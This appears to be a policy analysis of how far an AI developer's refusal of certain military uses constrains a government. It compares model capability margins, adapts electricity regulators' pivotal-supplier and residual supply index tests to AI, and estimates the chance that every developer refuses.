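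This matters if one of the other three developers refuses a use in the future. If the Pentagon badly needed a replacement, it could lift its own ban and ask Anthropic, which had refused only two uses. For those two uses, the December count is at most three developers. For any other use, Anthropic is a fourth possible supplier, though reversing the ban would be embarrassing for the Pentagon.

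## Measuring how far ahead the refusing developer is

How much a government loses by switching suppliers depends on the capability margin, which is how much better the refusing developer's model is than the best willing supplier's for the use in question. Counting suppliers does not measure this margin, because every model that passes the filters is counted equally.

Published comparisons rarely use that definition. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives results from the company's own software engineering test, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 65.5 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. The 20-point lead is over Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and a government that Anthropic refused would lose both. The best model from any other company, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, completed 41.5 per cent, so the margin for that government would be 24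 points.

### Points on an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether a five-point lead is large, so Epoch now also estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score, and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. A five-point lead is therefore very unlikely to be a measurement error, though it could still be too small to matter to a particular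 buyer.

Scores can change after a model's release, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166 points and Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October they had 169 and 166. The margin had grown from two points to three although neither model had changed, presumably because Epoch had added test results.

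Anthropic had no measurable lead over OpenAI or Google when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. In Epoch AI's index scores from that spring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 155.3 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6. The ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. Anthropic topped the index for the first time in two years when Fable 5 came out in June, according to the news site ProPakistani. Claude was hard to replace in February because it was already on the classified networks, and its general capability mattered little.

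The margin in that dispute also depended on which rivals were willing to work with the Pentagon. For a few days, xAI was the only one that had agreed to its terms for classified work. Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July, scored 147.4 points, about eight fewer than Opus 4.6, though xAI may have had a better model by then. When OpenAI announced an agreement, the general margin fell to about zero, even though no model had improved in the meantime.

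### Converting points into months

A lead in months is easier to compare with a government's deadlines than a lead in points. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra comes to

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

Epoch AI had earlier estimated the rate at about 15 points a year, which gives a lead of 4.0 months, so the choice of rate hardly changes the result.

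But the lead did not last four months. On November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. These are the two models that top the index in Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The calculation shows how long the frontier as a whole usually takes to rise by five points. A rival may need much less time, because it doesn't wait for the leader's release before starting on its next model. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-6.2 Astra long before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Fable 5.2's score.

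Another method uses release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes a model's score and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat it. By that method, GPT-6 Astra was not behind on the morning of November 9, because nobody had yet released anything better. The same five-point lead can therefore mean four months if one uses the trend, no time if one looks back at release dates, or eight days if one waits to see when a rival catches up.

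Epoch AI puts open-weight models an average of eight points and four months behind the best closed models in 2026. At the trend of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If a company releases a model eight points better than anything before it, last week's best model is immediately eight points behind but only a week old. A lag calculated from dates can therefore be much shorter than one calculated from the trend.

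A government facing a refusal wants to know how soon a willing supplier will match the model it has lost. Nobody can measure that in advance, but the history of the index gives a rough idea. According to Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data, the record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about once every three and a half months. The wait could be longer if the next leader also refuses, or shorter because a company can match the old leader's model without taking the record.

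Leads of that length are shorter than the Pentagon's delays, such as the 203 days between the announcement of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil and its release there. If a government needs six months to install any replacement after a developer refuses, a four-month lead may end before the replacement is running, as long as the government installs the rival's latest version.

### Success on the buyer's own tasks

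A ministry mostly cares how much of its own work the second-best model would get wrong. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring this than the ECI does. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was five points ahead on the ECI, and it succeeded almost twice as often on these projects.

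Whether that margin is large depends on what happens to the failures. If people redid every project the model got wrong, they would redo 59 out of 100 with Fable 5.2 and 79 with GPT-6 Astra, about a third more work. A buyer can estimate the cost of that extra work. If nobody checks the results, the 20 extra failures could cost far more than redoing them would.

Fable models do better relative to Astra models in Epoch's tests on its own work than they do on its index. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent, although Astra was almost certainly the more capable model by the index. In November, Hong found GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on such work, although the two were about level on the index.

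| Date in 2026 | Models compared | Claude's margin on the ECI | Claude's margin on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 and OpenAI's best on each test | 1 point | 24 points (Mercor's software engineering test) |
| October | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | −3 points | 0 points (Epoch's own work) |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | 5 points | about 20 points (freelance projects) |
| November 17 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0 points | 17 points (Epoch's own work) |

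Points on the ECI and percentage points on a test are different units, so we can't compare the sizes of the two margins, but we can compare whether Claude was ahead, level or behind. In October, Claude was behind on the index and level on the tasks. In November, it was level on the index and ahead on the tasks. An assessor who looked only at the index would have underestimated what Epoch itself stood to lose if Anthropic refused it.

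The freelance figures don't show that Claude is always better at practical work than its index score implies, because Anthropic published them itself and other tests favour OpenAI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, chip design and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Earlier in the autumn, Lee similarly found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. If a government wants a model to write code, the developer with the higher overall score may therefore be the one that is behind.

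None of these tests covers the work of a defence ministry, and Kan and colleagues left out government work on purpose. A ministry would have to run its own test, which it could reasonably base on Epoch's. Epoch chose 11 tasks that its staff do, gave each AI about the same background a new employee would get, allowed one attempt without human help, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The test's weakness is that it has so few tasks. If the November test used the same 11, a 17-point difference amounts to less than two tasks' worth of marks. A ministry deciding whether it can do without a supplier should use more tasks and test the versions it could install.

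### How far behind open-weight models are

If every closed developer refused, the margin that mattered would be the one over the best open-weight model the government was prepared to use.

Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index on September 1, below Epoch's average of eight points early in the year. The gap reopens whenever a closed developer releases a new model, so a single day's figure is weak evidence of the trend. Higher spending on training could widen the gap, or narrow it if more companies can afford to compete.

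The lag is longer for some kinds of work, such as cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 171. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

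The lag can also be longer for a government that excludes models from certain countries. On December 3, the best open-weight model overall was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which Raschka calculates was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ministry that has to rely on open weights is therefore about three months behind the frontier, or about six if it will not run Chinese models. These figures use an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

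A model that is months behind may still be good enough. In offline experiments described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked out, without human input, how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Epoch could not get the same result against Chrome, though it thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. The six-month lag would therefore have made no difference to an agency trying to get into computers running Firefox, but it might have made the same operation impossible against a target using Chrome.

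Mozilla similarly distinguishes tasks by length. It estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to reach the task lengths that closed models can handle. The best closed models can do work that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, but either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open source and has an interest in that conclusion. Even so, a lead is useful to any buyer only if the task is hard enough that the better model succeeds and the other fails.

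### Models the public cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer than the published one.

Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November but kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). A government agency might well be one of those groups, so the public version's score could understate what the agency would lose if Anthropic refused. The safeguards can also affect the score. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the system handed about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI). Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, so nobody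 could evaluate it independently.

Rivals also have unreleased models. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, about two weeks before the public got it. A government that had just lost one supplier could ask another for similar early access. The published margin can therefore be too small or too large, so an assessor should ask each company what it would be willing to deliver. A model that the refuser would never have sold to the government does not count towards the margin.

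### What the lead in Mythos was worth

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available evidence of how much a government will want a leading model from a company it is trying to exclude. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, after the Pentagon had ordered the removal of the company's products. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's own report, the model had the best score on every evaluation reported, often by a wide margin over other companies' models.

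Its lead in cybersecurity was real but not very large. Mantell and Stewart give it 165 points on the cyber index, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released later in April. The cyber frontier rose from about 157 in March to 171 by September, or 28 points a year, twice the general rate. At that pace, the three-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably worth only about six weeks.

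OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos, by September at the latest, when GPT-6 Astra scored 171. OpenAI says that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework and scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 78.5 per cent. So a rival needed no more than about five months to pass Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic also had Mythos 5, and without independent tests it is impossible to tell whether Astra had passed that too.

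Federal agencies still wanted Mythos in June, even though GPT-5.5 had been available for weeks and scored almost as well on the index. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes agencies clamouring for new AI tools without guidance from the White House, whose attempt to ban Anthropic's products had failed. Mythos may have been better at their particular work than a general cyber score can show. Its reputation and restricted release may also have made it more attractive.

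The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, went further than asking. It belongs to the Defense Department, so the March order to remove Claude applied to its parent organisation. Yet by June parts of the NSA were using Mythos 5, a successor to the April preview, so they had obtained a new Anthropic model after the order. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 23, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that some of them had lost it. The wording suggests that other parts kept access, and that the loss resulted from the government's dispute with Anthropic rather than from Anthropic withholding the model.

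Anthropic does not seem to have won any concession on use as a result of the demand for Mythos. The Pentagon went on removing Claude until October and defended its designation of the company in court. An individual agency could have quietly accepted Anthropic's limits in return for access, but if it wanted Mythos for cyber work, that would have been a small concession, because neither of the disputed bans covered such work.

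Anthropic's lead was in hacking, while the uses it had refused involved weapons and surveillance. A government could put AI in charge of a weapon without the world's best hacking model. To use the demand for Mythos as pressure over the refused uses, Anthropic would have had to withhold Mythos from agencies until the Pentagon accepted its terms. In February it had instead offered to keep supplying Claude for all other uses.

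## Testing whether the government can do without one supplier

A government can do without even a developer that is well ahead of its rivals if the disputed use does not need the better model. But a developer with no lead can be indispensable for a while, as Anthropic was on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. Electricity regulators faced a similar problem about 25 years ago, when a power company with a small market share could sometimes charge almost any price because the grid could not meet demand without it. They responded with tests that leave out one supplier and check whether the others can meet demand.

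### Why market shares failed in electricity

Electricity was expensive to store in bulk, so power stations had to match demand at every moment. Spare capacity was plentiful on a mild night, when no single seller mattered much, but on the hottest afternoon of the year it could be smaller than one company's capacity.

California spent $15 billion on electricity between April 1998 and May 2000, then $38 billion between May 2000 and June 2001, largely because sellers used their market power. The usual measures of concentration gave little warning. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, told a workshop of regulators that prices could be well above cost even with an HHI below 2,000. Sheffrin worked for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid.

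Sheffrin's figures for the peak hour of 2001 show that a grid can depend on a seller with a small share of supply. Total supply was 47,155 megawatts and demand was 45,197, which left 1,958 to spare. The largest seller had 3,683 megawatts, or 7.8 per cent of supply, and without it the grid would have been 1,725 megawatts short. Any seller with more than 4.2 per cent of supply was also indispensable that hour. A regulator looking for shares above 20 per cent, a common threshold at the time, would not have flagged any of these sellers.

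### The pivotal supplier test and the residual supply index

A supplier is pivotal if all the others together cannot meet demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity sales in the United States, introduced a test for this in 2001. In April 2004 it replaced that test with two screening tests, according to Bates White, an economics consultancy. One is a refined version of the pivotal supplier test.

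FERC's *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2007) sets out the calculation. It starts with uncommitted capacity, meaning what a seller has left after setting aside reserves, the needs of its own customers and long-term sales. FERC adds up the uncommitted capacity of every seller in the area, plus whatever the transmission lines can bring in, and subtracts wholesale demand at the annual peak. A seller fails if its own uncommitted capacity is at least as large as the remainder:

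seller's capacity ≥ total supply − demand

A seller that fails can still present evidence that it has no market power. A seller fails the other screen if it has at least 20 per cent of uncommitted capacity in any season. Several utilities wanted FERC to drop this screen because it ignores demand. FERC kept it because a large share can also give a seller market power at off-peak times or help it coordinate with others, and the pivotal supplier screen covers only a seller acting alone at the peak. FERC (2019) later excused many sellers from submitting the screens in regional markets that have their own monitoring.

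Sheffrin's objection to a yes-or-no test was that a seller can push prices up when it is close to being pivotal but not quite there. The residual supply index (RSI) keeps the information that the yes-or-no answer throws away:

RSI = (total supply − largest seller's supply) / total demand

When the index is below 1, the seller is pivotal. The seller's supply excludes anything it has already contracted to deliver to customers. At California's annual peak, the index was 0.86 in 2000, 0.96 in 2001 and 0.94 in 2002. CAISO told FERC that its own analysts had been using the index for four years before FERC's early test came up for discussion.

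Sheffrin proposed that a market should pass only if the RSI stayed above 1.10 for at least 95 per cent of the hours in a year, which allows about 438 hours below that level. The extra 10 per cent was a margin in case sellers colluded. The presentation offers these numbers for discussion, so they are not an established threshold. All five suppliers in Sheffrin's illustration failed this test in 2000, with the index below 1.10 for 19.5 to 23.3 per cent of hours. Another 5,050 megawatts of capacity, a tenth of peak demand, would have let two pass, and the other three would still have failed narrowly.

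The evidence that a low RSI leads to high prices is suggestive. Sheffrin plotted the index against the markup, the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price, for peak hours in the summer of 2000. The markup was significantly correlated with both the RSI and the load on the system. But Sheffrin gave no figure for the strength of the relationship, and the data came from one market during a crisis. The RSI also tends to be low when load is high, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Sheffrin called for more work on other markets.

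There is a theoretical reason to expect the link. In the model of competition that Sheffrin used, a firm's markup in dollars is

price − marginal cost = Q / (S′ − D′)

Q is the amount the firm sells, S′ is how much more its rivals produce when the price rises by a dollar, and D′ is how much demand changes for the same price rise, which is zero or negative. If rivals are already producing at full capacity, S′ is zero. If customers do not buy less either, D′ is also zero, so the denominator is zero and nothing in the model limits the price. This supports treating an RSI near 1 as a warning, but it does not show that the threshold should be 1.10.

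### Removing three suppliers at once

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses a stricter test. It used to cap the bids of power stations that it had to run because congested lines kept cheaper electricity out. In 2003 it proposed to lift the caps wherever there was enough local competition, defined as the absence of "three or fewer jointly pivotal suppliers". FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Compliance Filings and Terminating Proceeding* (2005) records that the commission accepted the idea in May 2004, subject to a fuller justification.

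Bowring and Josyula (2015), in *Overview of Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, list the quantities involved. For each supplier, PJM removes that supplier and the two largest others:

three-supplier RSI = (total supply − two largest − supplier tested) / demand

A supplier fails PJM's test if demand exceeds the supply left after removing that supplier and the two largest others. In a market with only three suppliers, nothing is left and all of them fail, so a market needs at least four for any to pass. PJM caps a failing supplier's bid only if the bid is above cost and PJM needs the plant to relieve the congestion.

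Bowring and Josyula, who work for PJM's independent market monitor, defend this strictness by arguing that capping a seller without market power costs nothing, because the cap sets the price that competition would have produced anyway, while failing to cap a seller with market power is expensive. Their first claim is too generous, because in the same 2004 ruling FERC found the caps unjust for plants that were capped at least 80 per cent of the time and could not cover their costs. In 2009 FERC upheld the test against complaints but told PJM to reform what happens to suppliers who fail, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Upholds PJM Supplier Test Decision but Requests Modifications* (2009).

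PJM still uses the test. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) rates the structure of PJM's local energy markets as not competitive, but the behaviour of sellers as competitive. A pivotal supplier can hurt buyers but may not do so, particularly when a regulator is ready to cap its price.

### A worked example

Suppose demand is 100 and three suppliers, A, B and C, can provide 70, 45 and 40. Without A, the other two can provide only 85, so A's RSI is 0.85 and A is pivotal. A fourth supplier, D, then gets clearance to sell 30.

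| Supplier | Capacity | RSI before D arrives | RSI after D arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| B | 45 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| C | 40 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| D | 30 | – | 1.55 |

D is the smallest of the four suppliers, but once it enters the market, A can no longer constrain the buyer by refusing alone. This is true even though A still has 38 per cent of the capacity and the HHI is still about 2,750, well above the antitrust threshold of 1,800. A and B could still constrain the buyer by refusing together, since C and D can provide only 70.

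Even before D arrives, A's power is limited. If A withdraws completely, the buyer still gets 85 of the 100 it wants and can give up whatever matters least. If A refuses only one use, it may not be able to stop any of the work. If the disputed use needs 20 and everything else needs 80, the buyer can give the disputed work to B and move other work to A, which is still willing to do it, so all the work still gets done.

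When a developer refuses only certain uses, the formula should count only the demand for those uses. Here that gives (45 + 40) / 20, or 4.25, so A is far from pivotal. Anthropic's refusal was of this kind, because it covered only two uses. A developer that withdraws entirely has more power, because the buyer can no longer move other work to it to free up the other suppliers' capacity.

### Applying the test to AI

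The following version for AI is this report's own adaptation. No regulator uses it, and it has no record of predicting anything. For a given refuser, use and date:

RSI = capacity of the other developers that count / demand for the use

A developer counts as an alternative supplier only if its model is capable enough, it can deploy the model by the required date, and it is willing to supply the government. Electricity regulators do not need to test for willingness, because they can assume that a rival power station will sell at some price.

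Whether the government can do without one supplier depends heavily on the date. Suppose A refuses a use that accounts for all 100 units of demand. B, C and D are willing to supply it, but only B is already cleared. C needs four months of security testing, and D needs a year to improve its model, which is not yet good enough. Capacity and demand stay constant.

| Time the government can wait | Developers that count | Their capacity | RSI for A |
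|---|---|---|---|
| One week | B | 45 | 0.45 |
| Six months | B and C | 85 | 0.85 |
| Two years | B, C and D | 115 | 1.15 |

A can block more than half of the use in the first week, but only 15 per cent after six months and none after two years. A developer can therefore estimate how long its refusal will constrain the government by finding the date on which its RSI passes 1.

For classified work at the Pentagon in February 2026, the one-week figure was 0 because no other developer's model was running there. Six months later, after most of the work had moved to rivals, the figure was probably above 1.

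Over two years, the result depends on whether the capability a task requires stays fixed. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average, so if a task needs only what Claude could do in February 2026, they should be able to do it well before February 2028. If the task is a contest with an adversary that is also upgrading, the required capability rises with the frontier, and a model four months behind may never reach it. Defending a network might be such a task, but sorting drone footage probably isn't.

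### One willing developer is usually enough

The comparison with electricity fails because capacity is limited differently in the two industries. A power station running at full output cannot serve another customer, and spare power stations are expensive. Monitoring Analytics (2024) describes PJM's capacity market as "always tight", with supply generally only slightly above demand. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can get. In the example, B could supply all 100 by itself, rather than only 45, if it had enough chips.

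The RSI for AI is therefore zero if no other developer counts and at least 1 if one does, so a 10 per cent margin has no purpose. This makes the test almost a yes-or-no question, closer to the pivotal supplier test that Sheffrin wanted to improve on.

PJM's version of the test applies better to AI. A market with four power companies may pass or fail, depending on how much the smallest can generate, but a market with four willing AI developers and enough chips always passes, because any one of them could do all the work if the other three refused. When there are enough chips, the test therefore only requires counting the willing developers.

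However, copying does not make the models equally good. FERC rejected a variant of its own test partly because the variant counted rival supply without considering its price. FTI Consulting (2019) similarly points out that the test used in California leaves out the costs of smaller competitors. An AI developer whose model barely passes the threshold counts as much as one with an excellent model, so an RSI above 1 means only that the government can go ahead, though it may have to accept more mistakes.

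### Whether the shortage of computing power changes this

One developer can meet all demand only if it has enough chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Chips were scarce in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in one year and that its customers still wanted more.

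Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Both are measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The article concludes that a shortage is near or has already begun, and notes that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours. It calls its estimates highly uncertain.

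A global shortage would matter to a government only if the government needed a large part of the supply. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce around 6 billion tokens a second on medium-length requests. It also estimates that Meta's employees, who are heavy users, each generate about a million output tokens a day.

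If all 3 million people with access to the Pentagon's portal used AI as intensively as Meta's staff do, within an eight-hour day, they would need about 104 million tokens a second, less than 2 per cent of what those chips can produce. If the Pentagon's demand then grew tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, that share would reach 15 per cent after two years. A single willing developer might struggle to provide that much. But most of the Pentagon's staff are unlikely to use AI as much as Meta's do, so the initial estimate is probably far too high.

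The disputed uses need much less computing power. If an agency gave a model 8,000 tokens of messages (about 6,000 words) from each of 340 million Americans every day, and got back a 1,000-token report on each person, the model would have to produce about 3.9 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips produces about 400,000 a second for requests of that size, so ten racks would be enough, out of some 27,000 sold. The estimate assumes a model like Kimi K2.6, which is probably smaller than the best closed models. Running one of the best closed models might take several times as many racks, but a willing developer could still find them. A shortage would make mass surveillance more expensive, but it wouldn't give a developer that refused to take part much more power to prevent it.

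Computing power on a classified network could be a tighter limit, because the government cannot send secret data to an ordinary commercial data centre. PJM has the same problem when a congested line cuts off part of its grid. Power stations elsewhere cannot help even if they are idle, so PJM tests each congested area separately. The AI version of the test should likewise count only the chips on the network where the work has to run. The Pentagon does not publish that figure. If it is small, a second willing developer would add little, because both developers would be competing for the same chips. The government would then lack hardware, and it could buy more chips or, since they are not tied to one model, take some away from the refuser.

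### How the test can mislead

The capability threshold should come from trials of the task itself, with an error rate that the agency would accept from its staff. The easiest mistake is to base it on the models instead. If an assessor defines the need as "what the refuser's model can do", a refuser with any lead becomes pivotal by definition. A threshold that is too low makes the refuser look less pivotal than it is, because it counts developers whose models would fail at the work. If the right threshold is uncertain, it is better to calculate the RSI at two or three thresholds and see whether the answer changes.

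Capacity that exists on paper may also be unavailable when the government needs it. To account for this in electricity markets, FERC deducts reserves and existing commitments and limits imports to what the lines can carry, and Sheffrin deducted plants that were out of service. Even so, for 2018, CAISO found 55 hours in which California's market was probably uncompetitive, significantly fewer than its own market monitor had found with the same index, mainly because they made different assumptions about supply and demand. An outsider's estimate of when an AI model will be running on a secret network should therefore have wide margins of error, since even two teams at one grid operator can disagree about power stations that they can both inspect.

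Willingness is the hardest of the three conditions to observe, and it can change in either direction. A developer that shares the refuser's objections may give way after seeing a rival punished or being offered a contract, while a developer that has agreed may back out under pressure from its employees. In the two-year example above, if C withdrew, A's RSI would fall from 1.15 to 0.75 and A would be pivotal again. The change is more abrupt when models can be freely copied, because losing one of two willing developers makes no difference to the RSI test but losing the other stops the use.

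PJM's monitor prefers false alarms because it thinks overlooking a pivotal seller does more harm than capping a harmless one. Someone who hopes a developer's refusal will prevent mass surveillance should prefer the opposite error, overlooking a pivotal developer. If they wrongly conclude that the developer is pivotal, they will trust a protection that does not exist and may not press for a law. They should therefore count a doubtful supplier as willing until there is good evidence that it would refuse.

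## Estimating the chance that every developer refuses

One willing developer with enough chips can do all the work a government wants done, so refusals by three of four qualified developers prevent little more than a single refusal would. How much one developer's refusal constrains the government therefore depends on the chance that every other qualified developer refuses too.

### How the chance falls as developers are added

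Suppose that each of n developers refuses with probability p and that each decides independently. Then

chance that all refuse = pⁿ

If each developer independently refuses with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance that all of them refuse is 64 per cent with two developers, 41 per cent with four and 17 per cent with eight. The government therefore finds a supplier 36 per cent of the time with two developers and 83 per cent of the time with eight, even though each company is equally reluctant. For an even chance that all eight refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 92 per cent.

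Developers do not really decide independently, since they follow the same news and watch what their rivals do. One way to allow for this is to suppose that 30 per cent of the time a shared norm makes all of them refuse together, and that otherwise each decides alone. If each developer's overall probability is still 0.8, its probability of refusing when the norm is absent, q, has to satisfy

0.3 + 0.7q = 0.8

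so q is 5/7, or about 0.71. The chance that all refuse is then

0.3 + 0.7 × (5/7)ⁿ

With four developers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.260, or 48 per cent. With eight, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.068, or 35 per cent.

| Developers | All refuse, deciding independently | All refuse, with the shared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | 56% |
| 4 | 41% | 48% |
| 8 | 17% | 35% |

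The norm barely changes the chance that every developer refuses when there are two developers, but it doubles that chance when there are eight. As more companies enter the market, the chance approaches zero without the norm but never falls below 30 per cent with it. In a crowded market, strengthening the norm is therefore more useful than persuading companies one at a time. With eight developers, making one of them certain to refuse raises the chance from 35 to 37 per cent, while making the norm hold 40 per cent of the time instead of 30 raises it to 44 per cent.

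The first refusal is also evidence that the norm is operating. Once one of eight developers has refused, the chance that the other seven also refuse is 21 per cent if they decide independently, but 43 per cent if the norm may be operating. The 30 per cent chance that the norm operates is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure.

A more serious problem, hidden by giving every company the same probability, is that some developers may be much less likely to refuse than others. If three developers each refuse with probability 0.95 and the fourth with 0.35, the average is still 0.8, but the chance that all four refuse independently is 30 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each refuses with probability 0.8. Even if their decisions are correlated, the chance that all four refuse cannot exceed the probability for the developer least likely to refuse. In February 2026 that developer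 was xAI. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard while Anthropic was still negotiating. From then on, refusals by OpenAI and Google could at most have delayed the disputed uses until Grok was ready.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem with the same arithmetic. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability a of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

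1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

In one of their examples, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. Replacing a with 1 − p gives the chance that a government finds a willing developer.

Bostrom and colleagues advise each person in their model to assume that their own estimate is the most favourable in the group, and to act only if the step still looks good. In their worked case, where the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. A developer with honest doubts about a military use could follow that advice. But the people in the model gain nothing for themselves by acting, whereas a developer that accepts gets a contract, so one that mainly wants the business has no reason to follow it.

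The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. But a developer may believe a use would be safer with its own involvement than with a rival's. OpenAI, for example, defended its Pentagon contract partly by saying that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

People also disagree about whether the disputed uses are harmful. If a use is good, one willing supplier is enough for the right result, and the danger is that an irreplaceable developer will block it by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a block as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and compare it to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. A shared norm could be mistaken too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, stresses their concession that the historical record does not support a general rule of conforming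 to the group.

### Why each refusal tempts the next company

The calculation above treats p as fixed, but a company's willingness depends partly on what its rivals do. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, use a toy model to argue that less scrupulous competitors undercut voluntary restraint. An institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, its competitors' average is r̄, and its payoff is

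β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The first term is the advantage of taking military work when competitors hold back, the second is the prestige of behaving well, and the third is the cost of restraint. The payoff is highest at

r = (γ − βr̄) / 2κ

or at zero if that is negative. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), an institution whose competitors show no restraint chooses 0.25. If the competitors' average rises above 0.375, it chooses zero. When all of them respond to one another in this way, they settle at 0.15.

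These values are assumptions, so the 0.15 is not a prediction about AI companies. But pⁿ plausibly overstates the chance that every developer refuses, because a company is most tempted to comply when all its rivals have refused.

Each supplier may also be more willing to accept a government's terms when there are many suppliers, because it can tell itself that refusing would change nothing. Google's 2018 AI principles listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" among the factors it would weigh. The 2025 revision, which Google explained in *Responsible AI*, kept a similar test. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) notes that when Google signed with the Pentagon in 2026, it could point out that it was not the only company to accept such terms. If p falls as n rises, adding suppliers weakens a refusal faster than the table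 shows.

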